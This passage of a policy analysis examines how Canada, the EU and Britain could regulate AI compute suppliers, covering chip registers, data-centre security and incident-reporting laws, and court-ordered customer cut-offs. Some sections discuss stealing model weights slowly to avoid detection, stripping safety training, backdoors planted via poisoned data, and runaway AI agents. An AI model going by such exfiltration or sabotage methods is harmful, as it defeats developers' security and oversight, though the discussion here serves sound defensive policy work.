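These rules would miss chips that are already in the country. Parliament could cover the largest holdings by requiring owners above the registration threshold to make a one-time declaration. Small holdings would stay off the register until their owners sold them, which is tolerable because older chips lose importance as newer ones arrive.

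Canada might also be able to use American records. The June text applies to exports to any foreign country, including allies, so the Commerce Department could end up with a list of the advanced chips in Quebec and their users. Ottawa could ask for a copy, but it would be unwise to rely on getting one, because the department does not have to keep the register and may waive the whole scheme.

A Canadian regulator with its own figures could compare import declarations with owners' reports. If importers had declared 40,000 GPUs and the registered data centres accounted for 30,000, after allowing for exports and small purchases, the regulator would know that about 10,000 were missing from its records. It could start its search with the companies that had bought them.

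## Requiring data centres to be secure and report incidents

Chip registers and location checks do not protect the models inside a data centre, because a thief can copy a model over a network without moving any chips. The European Union, Britain and Canada have recent cybersecurity laws or bills about break-ins and breakdowns at important companies, such as banks and power companies. These are not AI laws, but the European and British ones also apply to infrastructure providers.

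### Theft, sabotage and breakdowns

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the finished model without paying to train it. A trillion-parameter model of 1,000 gigabytes, or 8,000 gigabits, fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes

8,000 ÷ 10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

A thief could instead copy one megabyte per second, which would take eleven and a half days but be much harder to notice among a data centre's ordinary traffic. The developer might not discover the theft for months, because it would still have its copy and its service would keep running. Meanwhile, the thief could remove the model's safety training and run it unmonitored.

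The main argument for a legal duty to secure data centres is that developers and cloud providers are likely to spend less on security than the public would want. A developer that has spent $100 million on training a model has good reason to protect it, but it risks only its own business, while other people would suffer the attacks that a stolen model made easier. The cloud provider has even less at stake, because the worst it can expect is to lose a customer and some of its reputation.

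The security duty has to cover more than one company because no single company controls every point of access. The developer manages its own accounts and software, the cloud provider manages the storage and the software that keeps customers apart, and the data centre operator controls physical access to the machines. Useful precautions include encrypting stored weights, requiring two people to approve any copy, and limiting how fast data can leave. At 100 kilobytes per second, copying one terabyte of weights would take nearly four months. Such a limit suits machines used for storage or training better than those that answer the public's questions, which have to send out data all day.

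A saboteur who cut the power to a data centre would stop a training run, but developers regularly save the half-trained model, so they would probably lose only hours of work. Someone who secretly altered the training data or the weights could do more damage, because the developer might release a model that misbehaves on a cue known only to the saboteur. Heim and colleagues also worry that attacks on widely used models could shut down dozens of critical services across a country.

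Data centres can fail without being attacked. In July 2022, two data centres serving an NHS trust failed during a heatwave. Most clinical computer systems at three hospitals went down, and the trust spent £1.4 million on the response, according to the UK government's policy paper *Data centres*. Ten operators earn 80% of the British data centre industry's revenue, so a fault at one of them can affect many customers.

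### Three cybersecurity laws

#### The EU's NIS2 directive

NIS2 is an EU directive, so each member state has to write it into its own law. It covers cloud providers and data centre operators, among other companies. These companies must manage the risks to their systems, including risks from their suppliers, and their senior managers must approve the measures.

NIS2 generally exempts small companies, those with fewer than 50 staff and either annual turnover or assets of no more than €10 million. An independent start-up with 30 employees, $300 million worth of H100 chips and no revenue yet would count as small. The directive's preamble also excludes data centres that a company runs for its own purposes, which could include one where a developer trains its models.

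#### The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain's existing 2018 regulations cover cloud providers but not data centre operators. The bill would add operators of data centres with at least one megawatt of computing equipment. The threshold would be ten megawatts for enterprise data centres, which serve only their owner. Operators would have to register with Ofcom, the communications regulator, take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, and report serious incidents, including near misses.

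Cloud providers answer to a different regulator, the Information Commission. If CoreWeave rented space from a separate operator in Britain, as it has from Core Scientific in the United States, two regulators would be responsible for the security of the same machines.

#### Canada's Bill C-8

Canada's Bill C-8 received royal assent in June 2026 and created the *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act* (Government of Canada, 2026), which places duties on *designated operators*. Schedule 1 of the Act lists vital services in finance, telecommunications, energy and transport (Government of Canada, 2026), and Schedule 2 is meant to list the classes of company that run them. Osler, a law firm, noted after the bill passed that Schedule 2 was still blank, so the Act had no designated operators.

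A cloud provider is therefore not covered directly. Suppose cabinet designates banks, and a bank keeps its payment records with a cloud company. The bank would have 90 days to set up a security programme that deals with the risks from outside suppliers, and it would have to tell its regulator about any material change in those suppliers. It would presumably write security terms into its cloud contract, but the cloud company would owe those duties to the bank, not the regulator. When the same company rents chips to Cohere, which is not in a listed sector, the Act imposes no duties on either company.

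Some telephone companies also rent out AI chips, as Telus does from a data centre in Rimouski, Quebec. Even if cabinet designates Telus, the duties apply only to systems whose failure could affect a vital service or system. The duties probably wouldn't cover an AI cluster that is separate from the telephone network.

C-8 relies on a schedule of companies, as AIGS Canada proposed for AIDA. But Parliament wrote the duties into the Act, so a newly added class of companies would know what it had to do. Cabinet can add a service only if it is vital to national security or public safety and falls within Parliament's authority, and the authority requirement may rule out many data centres.

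#### Deadlines, penalties and status

The table compares the three. The British penalties come from Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)*. The Canadian deadline and penalty come from ThreeShield's *Canada's Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act*, which describes the version of the bill that the House of Commons passed in March 2026.

| | NIS2 | UK bill | Bill C-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
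| Infrastructure providers covered | Medium and large cloud providers and data centre operators | Medium and large cloud providers; data centres above the megawatt thresholds | None directly |
| Deadline for reports | 24 hours, fuller report at 72 hours, final report a month later | 24 hours, fuller report at 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for large providers, and €7 million or 1.4% for medium ones | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | $15 million a day |
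| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Before Parliament | Passed, with duties to start in phases |

NIS2 has been in force since 2023, but its effect depends on national laws. Member states had until October 2024 to pass them, and in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not finished.

In Britain, the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The data centre duties also need further regulations after the bill passes. Baker McKenzie (2026) expected the full regime to take effect by 2028. In Canada, cabinet chooses the starting dates (BLG, *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act*, 2025).

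### The British threshold in AI chips

The megawatts in the British bill refer to *rated IT load*, the power supply to the computing equipment in normal operation, excluding cooling. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself. Nvidia's server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, since it also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans. That is about 1,275 watts per chip. With another 10% for network switches and storage, each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so one megawatt supports

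1,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 700 H100s.

Ten megawatts would support about 7,000 GPUs. Rubin GPUs draw more power, so one megawatt supports only about 400 of them, or slightly more if Nvidia's figure for its 100-megawatt site includes cooling.

The 10,000-chip data centre in Quebec would need about 14 megawatts, so it would pass either threshold if it were in Britain. The university consortium's 800 H100s would need 1.1 megawatts, so a building that held only those chips would only just be covered. The thirteen H100s needed to run a stolen trillion-parameter model use 18 kilowatts, far below either threshold. The bill would therefore protect many of the places where developers train and store models, but a thief could run a copy almost anywhere.

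One megawatt is a low threshold for an AI law, but this bill is meant to keep services running, and a one-megawatt site that stores hospital records matters as much as one full of GPUs. The ten-megawatt threshold for enterprise sites is harder to defend for AI. A developer training models privately in its own building could install nearly 4,000 Rubin GPUs without reaching it. At 16-bit precision and 40% of full speed, those chips would perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about 18 days. The model weights could be worth stealing, yet the bill's data centre duties would not apply. The government says it can adjust the scope later, and a lower threshold for sites that train large models would be sensible.

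### Who would report a stolen model

Suppose an intruder steals a password from a cloud provider's administrator and copies a developer's weights. The developer's chatbot keeps working.

Under NIS2, the cloud provider would have to report the theft within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A 2024 Commission regulation specifies which incidents are serious enough to report. For cloud providers, these include a suspected attack that compromises the confidentiality of stored data, even if only one customer is affected. If the thief had broken into the building instead, the data centre operator would have to report it as well.

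Britain's 2018 regulations would not require the cloud provider to report this theft, because they apply only to incidents that significantly disrupt a service. Under the bill, companies would also have to report breaches that could have a significant impact but have not yet disrupted anything, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*. The provider would then probably have to report the theft to the Information Commission and send a copy to the National Cyber Security Centre. Later regulations will define "significant", and a definition based on the number of customers affected could exclude this theft.

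The British bill would also require the provider to tell affected customers, which matters because the developer may not know about the theft. Exclaimer, an email software company, told Business Quarter that such warnings can resemble fraudulent messages, since both may include instructions to change passwords. The provider and its customers should therefore agree in advance on how to confirm that a warning is genuine.

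In Canada, C-8 would require a report of the theft only if the model was part of a designated operator's critical system, such as a bank's payment system. In that case the bank would report, not the cloud provider. Canada's privacy law might require a report if the thief had also taken personal information. AIDA would not have required one for the theft itself, because its incident duty depended on serious harm from a system in use.

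All three laws fail if the intruder instead uses the *developer's* password, because the cloud provider's systems will treat the copy as a normal download. The provider may never notice and is unlikely to have anything to report. Only the developer can reliably detect this kind of theft, so a law on infrastructure providers has to be paired with a duty on developers to report stolen weights.

A report within 24 hours can warn other companies with the same weakness, and it lets investigators ask for the logs before the provider deletes them. It comes too late to stop copying that took 13 minutes.

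### Who would report an attacking agent

In the second case, a customer rents sixteen chips and uses them to run an open model as an *agent*, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agent breaks into a hospital's records and a power company's network.

The hospital and the power company would probably have to report the attack under NIS2 or the British bill. In Canada, the power company might have to report it under C-8 if cabinet had designated its class of operator, but C-8 does not cover the health care sector. Their reports might include the internet address the attack came from, which would lead investigators to the cloud provider but not to the customer's name.

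The provider probably has nothing to report, even though it holds that name. Its machines ran as a paying customer instructed, and NIS2 requires it to report incidents that significantly affect its own services. The British position is less clear. One of the government's categories for data centres covers "any other incidents" likely to have a significant impact in the UK. Read broadly, that could include an attack launched from a British data centre, but the centre's operator would seldom know about it, and the cloud provider reports under separate rules.

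Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AIGS Canada identified this weakness more generally. He supported C-8 but told a Commons committee that cybersecurity work had to be "rethought, or at least updated" for AI agents, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*.

### Extending cybersecurity law or writing AI duties

Britain has started to extend its cybersecurity law to AI. On 12 October 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would consider how its cybersecurity bill could better protect essential services against emerging threats (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later, the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

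Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the amendment would, after very little debate, give ministers broad powers to inspect and test AI companies. She writes that a developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier to a data centre that used its model. That would reverse the usual order of the value chain and be an odd way to start regulating developers.

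Smith also cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Those delays happened without the amendment, so they are weak evidence of its effect. Requiring data centres to report break-ins also gives developers no obvious reason to keep a model out of Britain.

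For infrastructure providers, extending cybersecurity law is better than creating a separate AI duty. The regulators, forms and deadlines already exist or soon will, and a provider needs much the same physical security and logging to protect medical records as to protect model weights. The British government estimates that its whole bill will cost less than £150 million a year across all sectors. A separate AI duty would often require a company to report the same break-in to two authorities while it was still trying to remove the intruder.

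However, general cybersecurity laws need two additions. The first is a duty to report the theft of an important model, no matter how few customers it affects. Providers can't normally tell which of their customers' files are model weights, so developers would have to tell them which storage holds a protected model. Developers hiding from regulators would not do this, but the purpose is to protect models from thieves, which most developers want.

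The second addition is a duty to report serious attacks that come *from* a customer's machines. It should apply whether or not AI was involved, because a provider often cannot tell an AI agent from a person by looking at network traffic. It should also be limited to cases such as a confirmed break-in or an attack on an essential service, since large hosting companies receive far more complaints than any regulator could read. To stop providers from avoiding the duty by ignoring complaints, the law could require them to staff a contact point and keep a record of the complaints they receive.

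A government can license data centres to set conditions before anything goes wrong. In October 2026, Singapore passed a law that will require licences for about two-thirds of its 70 data centres, with fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of a company's turnover in Singapore (Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). Licensing gives the regulator more control over security, but every operator has to go through it, including those with no AI chips.

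## Ordering a provider to cut off a customer

A provider can stop an attack run on its machines within minutes by cutting off the customer, whereas reporting the attack does not stop it. It can also stop a training job this way if the developer has ignored a regulator. But a mistaken cut-off can do a lot of harm, so a legislature that creates a power to order cut-offs has to be careful about who may use it and how.

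### Contract, capability and order

Cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend an account that breaks its rules or endangers other customers. Suspending an account this way is fast and needs no statute, but the provider decides alone and the customer may have no quick way to reverse the decision. Amazon suspended the social network Parler in January 2021 over violent posts. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about a month. A provider that competes with a customer, or depends on its business, is also a poor judge of when to cut that customer off.

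A legislature could instead require providers to have the technical means to shut a customer down, as California's SB 1047 would have done. This would ensure that providers can carry out a shutdown order, but wouldn't settle when to give one. An intruder who took over the shutdown tool could switch off other people's services. But providers already have such tools for suspending customers who don't pay, so the requirement adds little danger if they can design the tool themselves. A useful version would require providers to be able to stop one cluster while the rest of the customer's account keeps running.

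The strongest option is to let a public authority order a provider to cut off a customer. Heim and colleagues give the example of disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, which its own developer might be unable to stop. The law can require the authority to show evidence and answer to a court, but the authority could still act hastily or for political reasons. LawAI, a legal research institute, criticises the use of powers that were not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the affected company, and wants legislation to fix this quickly.

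A statute that creates the power to order a cutoff also needs to require providers to have the technical means to carry it out. It can leave providers' contracts with customers mostly unchanged, though it might require providers to give a suspended customer reasons.

### Google and the runaway distributor

Canadian courts already order companies to help stop wrongs that other people commit. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, sued a former distributor, Datalink, for relabelling its product and using its trade secrets to build a competing one. Datalink ignored several court orders, left the province and kept selling online. Google agreed to remove 345 of Datalink's pages from its search results, but Datalink moved the material to new pages, and the removals affected only google.ca. A court then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide.

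In *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), seven of the Supreme Court of Canada's nine judges upheld that order. It was an *interlocutory injunction*, a court order that normally lasts until trial. The court asked whether there was a serious issue to be tried, whether Equustek would suffer irreparable harm without the order, and whether the balance of convenience favoured granting it. The underlying question was whether the order was just and equitable in all the circumstances.

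Google argued that it was not a party to the lawsuit. The majority answered that courts have long made orders against innocent third parties. A *Norwich order* makes a company disclose information, such as the identity of an anonymous wrongdoer, and a *Mareva injunction* freezes assets and can bind the bank that holds them. The trial judge gave the example of a warehouse, which a court could order to stop shipping a manufacturer's goods. A cloud provider looks more like that warehouse than a search engine does.

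The court issued the order because Google was "the determinative player in allowing the harm to occur", since Datalink could not run a viable business without appearing in Google's search results. The order did not make Google liable for Equustek's losses or require it to monitor the internet.

The two dissenting judges thought Google had not aided the breach, since Datalink broke the earlier order as soon as it put up a website, whether or not anyone found it through Google. They also objected that the order was permanent in practice and needed constant updating, and that nobody had shown it worked. Customers could still reach Datalink through other search engines, links or email.

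The majority accepted the worldwide reach because Google did business in British Columbia, could make the change from one place, and admitted that most countries would treat selling pirated goods as wrong. If compliance broke another country's law, Google could ask for the order to be changed. A federal court in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States in late 2017, but in 2018 the British Columbia court declined Google's request to change it. A provider under a worldwide order can therefore face contradictory rulings.

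### Blocking a pirate television service

In November 2019 Canada's Federal Court ordered several internet service providers to block two websites that sold pirated television under the name GoldTV. The sites' operators had hidden their identities and ignored an earlier order. One provider, Teksavvy, appealed, but the Federal Court of Appeal dismissed its appeal in *Teksavvy Solutions Inc. v. Bell Media Inc* (2021). In March 2022 the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada denies Teksavvy Solutions Inc leave to appeal*.

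Both sides in the appeal accepted a stricter test than the one in Equustek. The broadcasters needed a *strong prima facie case*, meaning a strong likelihood of winning at trial, and the court found that they easily had one. They did not have to exhaust every other remedy first. The judges thought it pointless to require this where a defendant will clearly stay anonymous and ignore the court.

The order's terms are as useful to a drafter as the test. The order listed the blocked addresses in a schedule that the court could amend, and the court did so three times in the first year. It included a procedure for correcting accidental blocking of lawful material, and it expired after two years. It required the broadcasters to pay the providers' reasonable extra costs and cover any third-party claims arising from the blocking.

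### The courts' tests applied to a cloud provider

The trial judge in Teksavvy also used eight factors from an English case about websites selling counterfeit goods. The Court of Appeal approved them as guidance, though not as a fixed checklist. The table applies them to a developer that keeps training on rented chips after a regulator told it to stop.

| Factor | Application to a cloud provider |
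|---|---|
| Necessity | The regulator should go to the developer first, unless it is hidden, out of reach or already defiant |
| Effectiveness | High, because the job stops when the chips do |
| Dissuasiveness | Other developers learn that defiance can cost them their compute |
| Complexity and cost | Low for a separate cluster, higher if projects share storage or login systems |
| Barriers to legitimate use | Serious if the order closes the whole account |
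| Fairness | The court weighs the possible harm against the losses of the customer and the people it serves |
| Substitution | Thousands of linked chips are harder to replace than a web address |
| Safeguards | The order needs an end date, preserved data and a quick way to challenge it |

A cut-off would be more effective than either of the real orders and harder to get around. The dissent in Equustek pointed out that people could find Datalink's websites in other ways, but a training job cannot continue once the provider switches off the chips it runs on. The developer could move a saved copy to another provider, so the regulator should send the order to every large provider. Equustek offers some precedent for this, because the Supreme Court noted that an earlier injunction against people blocking logging roads had covered everyone who had notice of it, including people nobody could name.

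Irreparable harm would be harder to prove. Equustek was already losing sales, and the broadcasters could not recover damages from people they could not find. A model in training may not have hurt anyone yet, and experts may disagree about whether it ever would. Parliament could let the court act when a developer has disobeyed a valid order to stop, without requiring separate proof that the model is dangerous. The developer could contest the danger earlier, when the regulator made the original order.

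The balance of convenience also differs. Google did not tell the courts that complying would cause it significant expense or inconvenience, whereas a cloud customer that is cut off could lose millions of dollars, and its own customers could lose services unrelated to the suspect job.

A worldwide cut-off would be much harder to justify than the order in Equustek. A Canadian court might well have jurisdiction over Amazon, and Amazon could presumably stop a customer's machines in Ohio remotely. But training a model without Canadian approval is lawful in most places, while selling pirated goods is not. An order should normally cover only machines in Canada, with a reasonable exception for a job that the customer moved abroad to escape the order.

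These cases might also have filled part of a gap in AIDA. The minister could not have ordered a company that only rented out chips to disconnect a customer. But if a foreign developer had ignored an order filed in the Federal Court, the minister could have cited Equustek and asked the court for a second order requiring the developer's data centre to cut it off. No court has made such an order against a provider of computing infrastructure, and the judges might have wanted clearer authority from Parliament.

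### One account, a training job and a hospital

Suppose a software company uses one cloud account for two projects. It is training a model on 4,000 H100s, with 60 days of training left, even though a regulator has told it to stop. It also runs the scheduling system for a hospital's operating rooms on twenty ordinary servers and uses eight GPUs to predict which patients will miss their appointments.

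An order to *close the account* would stop both projects. The hospital would fall back on telephones and paper, and would probably cancel operations. The provider might not have known that a hospital was involved, because its customer is the software company.

An order to stop only the 4,000 machines would spare the hospital, but the company could rent another 4,000 the same afternoon. Equustek had the same problem when Google removed individual pages. The court solved it by widening the order to whole websites, but the equivalent order here would cover the whole account and so cut off the hospital too.

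A *cap* avoids the choice. The order could forbid the company and its affiliates to use more than 16 AI chips at a time. The rest of the training needs 4,000 × 60 = 240,000 chip-days, so 16 chips would take 15,000 days, or about 41 years. The scheduling system, which uses eight GPUs, would keep running. A cap also removes a developer's incentive to put an essential service in its account to deter a cutoff order.

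If both projects use the same storage or login system, freezing one may lock out the other. The provider should stop the training immediately but have perhaps a day to separate the shared systems. A cap would not stop an attacking AI agent, which may need only a few chips. The order should instead disconnect the particular machines the agent is using and bar the customer from starting replacements until someone has investigated.

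The hospital needs rights of its own, since it did nothing wrong and has no contract with the provider. The order should give a telephone number that someone answers at night, and the statute should let anyone whose essential service has failed ask the court to change the order immediately.

### Drafting the procedure

A court is the safest choice to decide whether a provider must cut off a customer, because it has no stake in AI policy or in the provider's business. But courts can be slow. The broadcasters got their first order against GoldTV within a week of suing, while the order against the internet providers took 107 days from the request. A large training job could finish in that time.

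A regulator therefore also needs an emergency power. It could order a cut-off on its own for up to 14 days, the limit on that first GoldTV order, and would need a judge's approval to extend it. A suitable condition would be a serious risk of imminent harm, the test in AIDA's 2022 text. The minister should not hold the power, because a politician is more likely to face pressure from a developer's rivals or supporters.

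A strong prima facie case is a sensible standard of evidence for any cutoff beyond the first 14 days. A provider's bills can show that 4,000 chips ran for 40 days, and a registry can show that nobody registered the model. Together they may prove a failure to register, but not that the model is dangerous. A fine and a deadline would normally be enough for a missed registration. Cutting off a developer that has not yet disobeyed an order should require further evidence, such as alarming test results, a credible whistleblower or a confirmed attack.

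**Notice.** Fairness normally requires hearing the customer first, but a developer with 15 minutes' warning could copy its half-trained model elsewhere. The provider should therefore pause the job and freeze the stored files, then tell the customer immediately, and the customer should get a hearing within about three days. The freeze resembles a Mareva injunction, as the customer still owns its files but can't move them. The provider must not delete anything, because the files are evidence and may be very valuable to a customer who wins.

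**Appeals.** The customer, the provider and anyone who depends on the service should be able to challenge the order. Every order should expire unless the regulator justifies extending it, and each extension should need a new justification. In Equustek, the court told Google it could apply to vary an order that had lasted too long, but when a government seeks the order, the burden should be on the government.

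**Who pays.** At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 4,000 idle chips cost

4,000 × 24 × 14 × $2 ≈ $2.7 million

over 14 days. Restarting from a saved copy costs little. Applicants for an injunction usually promise to pay damages if it proves unjustified, but courts often excuse governments from this, so the statute should settle the matter. It could make the government pay the provider's costs in every case, as the broadcasters did in Teksavvy, and the customer's direct losses if a court finds that the order lacked adequate grounds. It should also protect a provider that obeys in good faith from being sued by the customer.

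Having to pay compensation might make a regulator with a small budget too cautious, which is a reason to pay it from general government funds. Limiting compensation to direct losses would leave some developers worse off, since a developer could lose its lead over a competitor during a two-week delay. But nobody could estimate the value of that lead reliably, and a claim for billions would discourage even well-founded orders.

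### The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

Proposals to let governments stop training became mainstream in 2026. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, under his proposal, audits would apply above a compute threshold and governments could shut down systems with unacceptable risks.

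In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

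The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. In a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI endorsed the letter and said it hoped to contribute to government-led work on such tools.

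These proposals target developers. None of Amodei's five headings places a duty on cloud providers or chip sellers, and his evaluators would work inside the AI companies. His earlier three-step plan does address hardware, by keeping American export controls in place while seeking coordination with China. The employees' letter is a single sentence, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, which leaves little room to assign roles. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act, an American bill, includes an emergency authority and imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

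Orders against developers are probably enough for the best-known companies. Anthropic complied when the Commerce Department acted against it in June, and a company with thousands of employees and a public share offering cannot easily train in secret. A cut-off order would be a backup for a developer that hides, refuses to comply or has lost control of its system. It would also suit some of Amodei's ideas better than others. A provider can stop a training run, but it could not enforce the 60- to 90-day wait, because it cannot tell from chip-hours whether a model is helping to design its successor or answering customers' emails. Embedded evaluators would have a much better chance of telling the difference.

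VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. In October he had objected that a draft bill written by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, would eventually cover much smaller companies (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post). He has a point about the threshold, since a few thousand H100s can reach it.

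In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that the proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic, though VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for strict limits. Agreement among the largest developers is weak evidence against regulatory capture, because they would gain if regulation kept out newcomers.

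Cut-off orders could further disadvantage start-ups against companies that own their hardware. A start-up that rents all its chips can lose access to them within hours, while Google has no outside cloud provider that a regulator could order to cut it off. Cutting the electricity to one of Google's data centres instead would also disable services used by millions of people. A fair statute would let the court impose the same cap on machines a developer owns as on those it rents, and send inspectors to check compliance.

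## Fitting supplier duties into Canadian law

A Canadian bill on suppliers would have to stay within Parliament's powers, respect the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, be effective against mostly foreign companies, and put a capable regulator in charge. AIDA never became law, so no court considered whether it met these requirements.

### Whether Parliament has the power

Canada's constitution gives the provinces power over "property and civil rights", which covers most contracts and local businesses. The provinces also control land use, largely through municipalities, and the generation of electricity. A data centre stands on provincially regulated land, draws power from a provincially regulated grid and rents out machines under provincial contract law, so a federal statute regulating it needs a specific justification.

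The provinces already use these powers. Since 2023, Quebec's energy minister has decided which new projects of 5 megawatts or more get electricity. The 10,000-chip data centre in the earlier examples would need about 14 megawatts, so the rule would apply to it in Quebec. New Brunswick also plans to change its laws to gain more control over electricity deals, Kervin (2026) reports in *New Brunswick to put proposed data centres through five-point test*. A spokesman for the federal industry department (ISED) accepted that municipalities remain "responsible for planning and zoning decisions", according to Unpublished's *The federal government is getting into AI data centres*.

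AIDA relied mainly on Parliament's power over trade and commerce, which has two branches. The first covers international and interprovincial trade. It would support a rule for a Quebec provider that rents chips to a customer in Ontario or France, and it clearly supports import declarations for chips. It would probably not support the same rule if the customer were in Montreal, since courts have long refused to let Parliament regulate an industry's local business just because some of its trade crosses borders.

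The second branch covers trade affecting the country as a whole. In *General Motors v. City National Leasing* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a right to sue under federal competition law and set out five questions for cases under this branch. The answers are a guide, and no single one is decisive. The table applies the five questions to two possible statutes.

| The court's question | Large compute suppliers must report capacity and customers | Every data centre needs a federal licence |
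|---|---|---|
| Is the law part of a general regulatory scheme? | Yes | Yes |
| Does an agency oversee the scheme? | Yes, if the statute provides one | Yes, if the statute provides one |
| Does it concern trade as a whole, not one industry? | Arguable, if it targets a danger to many industries | Probably not |
| Would the provinces be constitutionally unable to pass it, even together? | Arguable, because any province could later withdraw | Probably not |
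| Would leaving out one province endanger the scheme? | Yes, because developers could rent there | Only in part |

The third and fourth questions are the hardest, and two later cases show how the court handles them. In 2011 the federal government asked whether it could replace the provinces' securities regulators with a national one. The court agreed with the government that capital markets matter to the whole economy, but held that this did not justify federal control of the everyday business of brokers and share offerings. It added that Parliament could probably legislate on systemic risk, meaning the risk of a failure that spreads through the financial system, and on national data collection.

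Ottawa then proposed a narrower plan. Willing provinces would pass matching securities laws, and a separate federal act would cover only systemic risk, with powers to gather data and issue urgent orders. The court unanimously upheld the plan in 2018.

A register of large clusters and a duty to report the biggest customers look much more like the 2018 plan than the 2011 one. A national scheme might be necessary because each province could see only part of a developer's use. If a developer divided a job equally among four providers in Quebec, Ontario, Alberta and British Columbia, each province would see only a quarter of it. The provinces could agree to share their records, but any of them could leave the agreement to attract data centres.

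A province challenging the law would answer that a developer can also rent chips in Ohio, so developers could avoid the scheme even if every province took part. It would add that banks have failed many times, while the worst AI harms are still forecasts. A drafter should therefore give Parliament evidence of the danger, state the purpose in the act, and leave out anything that looks like ordinary business regulation, such as rules on prices, service quality or building design.

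Parliament could also use its criminal law power, which requires a prohibition, a penalty and a purpose such as public safety. An act could forbid anyone to supply more than a set amount of compute to a customer they have not identified. The Supreme Court has upheld quite detailed regulation under this power, including federal controls on toxic substances in 1997, though that decision was only five to four. Parliament can also declare a local work to be "for the general advantage of Canada", which brings it under federal authority. It did so for nuclear facilities, and that declaration is part of the legal basis for the nuclear regulator that AIGS Canada took as its model. A declaration covering large data centres would solve most of the legal problem, but the provinces would resent it, and Ottawa needs them to supply the electricity.

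Cooperation would be more likely to survive a court challenge, though it may not happen. The 2018 securities plan never took effect despite the ruling, and the organisation preparing it shut down in 2021.

### What a provider can report without a warrant

Section 8 of the Charter protects everyone, including companies, against "unreasonable search or seizure". When the state takes information, a court asks whether someone reasonably expected it to stay private and, if so, whether a reasonable law authorised the state to take it. The state can also breach section 8 by getting information from a third party.

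In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), police had an IP address linked to child sexual abuse images and asked the internet provider, without a warrant, whose account it was. The Supreme Court held that this was a search because the name and address, though not very private alone, connected a person to what he had done online. In *R. v. Bykovets* (2024), police investigating fraudulent purchases got two IP addresses from a payment processor, again without a warrant. The court held, five to four, that the IP addresses themselves were protected because they can be the first step towards a detailed picture of someone's online life.

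A duty to report large compute customers would go further than the police did in either case in one respect, because it would affect people who are not suspected of anything. But the government would learn much less about each of them. A report that a company used three million chip-hours last year does not show what anyone read, wrote or searched for. Few individuals would be reported at all, because a customer paying $2 per chip-hour would have to spend about $5.6 million on H100s to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

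Courts also accept that a business in a regulated field should expect to hand over some records. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that tax officials could demand documents without a warrant, although it counted the demand as a seizure. In *R. v. Jarvis* (2002), it ruled that officials can no longer use their audit powers, and need a warrant, once their main purpose is to establish that someone committed a crime.

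So a reporting duty would probably survive a challenge if it

- collected the customer's name, its owners, the type of chip and the total use, and left out internet addresses and records of network traffic;
- applied only above a high threshold;
- let the regulator use the reports only to enforce the AI statute; and
- let the regulator pass a report to the police only on reasonable grounds to suspect a crime, as FINTRAC does with bank reports.

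The first item means a Canadian drafter should not copy the record-keeping clause in California's SB 1047, which covered internet addresses. A provider may keep those addresses for its own purposes, and an investigator who needs them can ask a judge. The names, birth dates and home addresses of a customer's owners are also sensitive. The provider could check these details and send the regulator only the names, unless the regulator had a reason to ask for more.

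No court has ruled on such a scheme, and the Supreme Court was closely divided in *Bykovets*. The threshold is probably the part most vulnerable to a legal challenge. If the government kept lowering it as training became more efficient, the reports would eventually cover small companies and individual researchers, and the argument that they involve only large businesses would fail.

### Foreign owners and machines abroad

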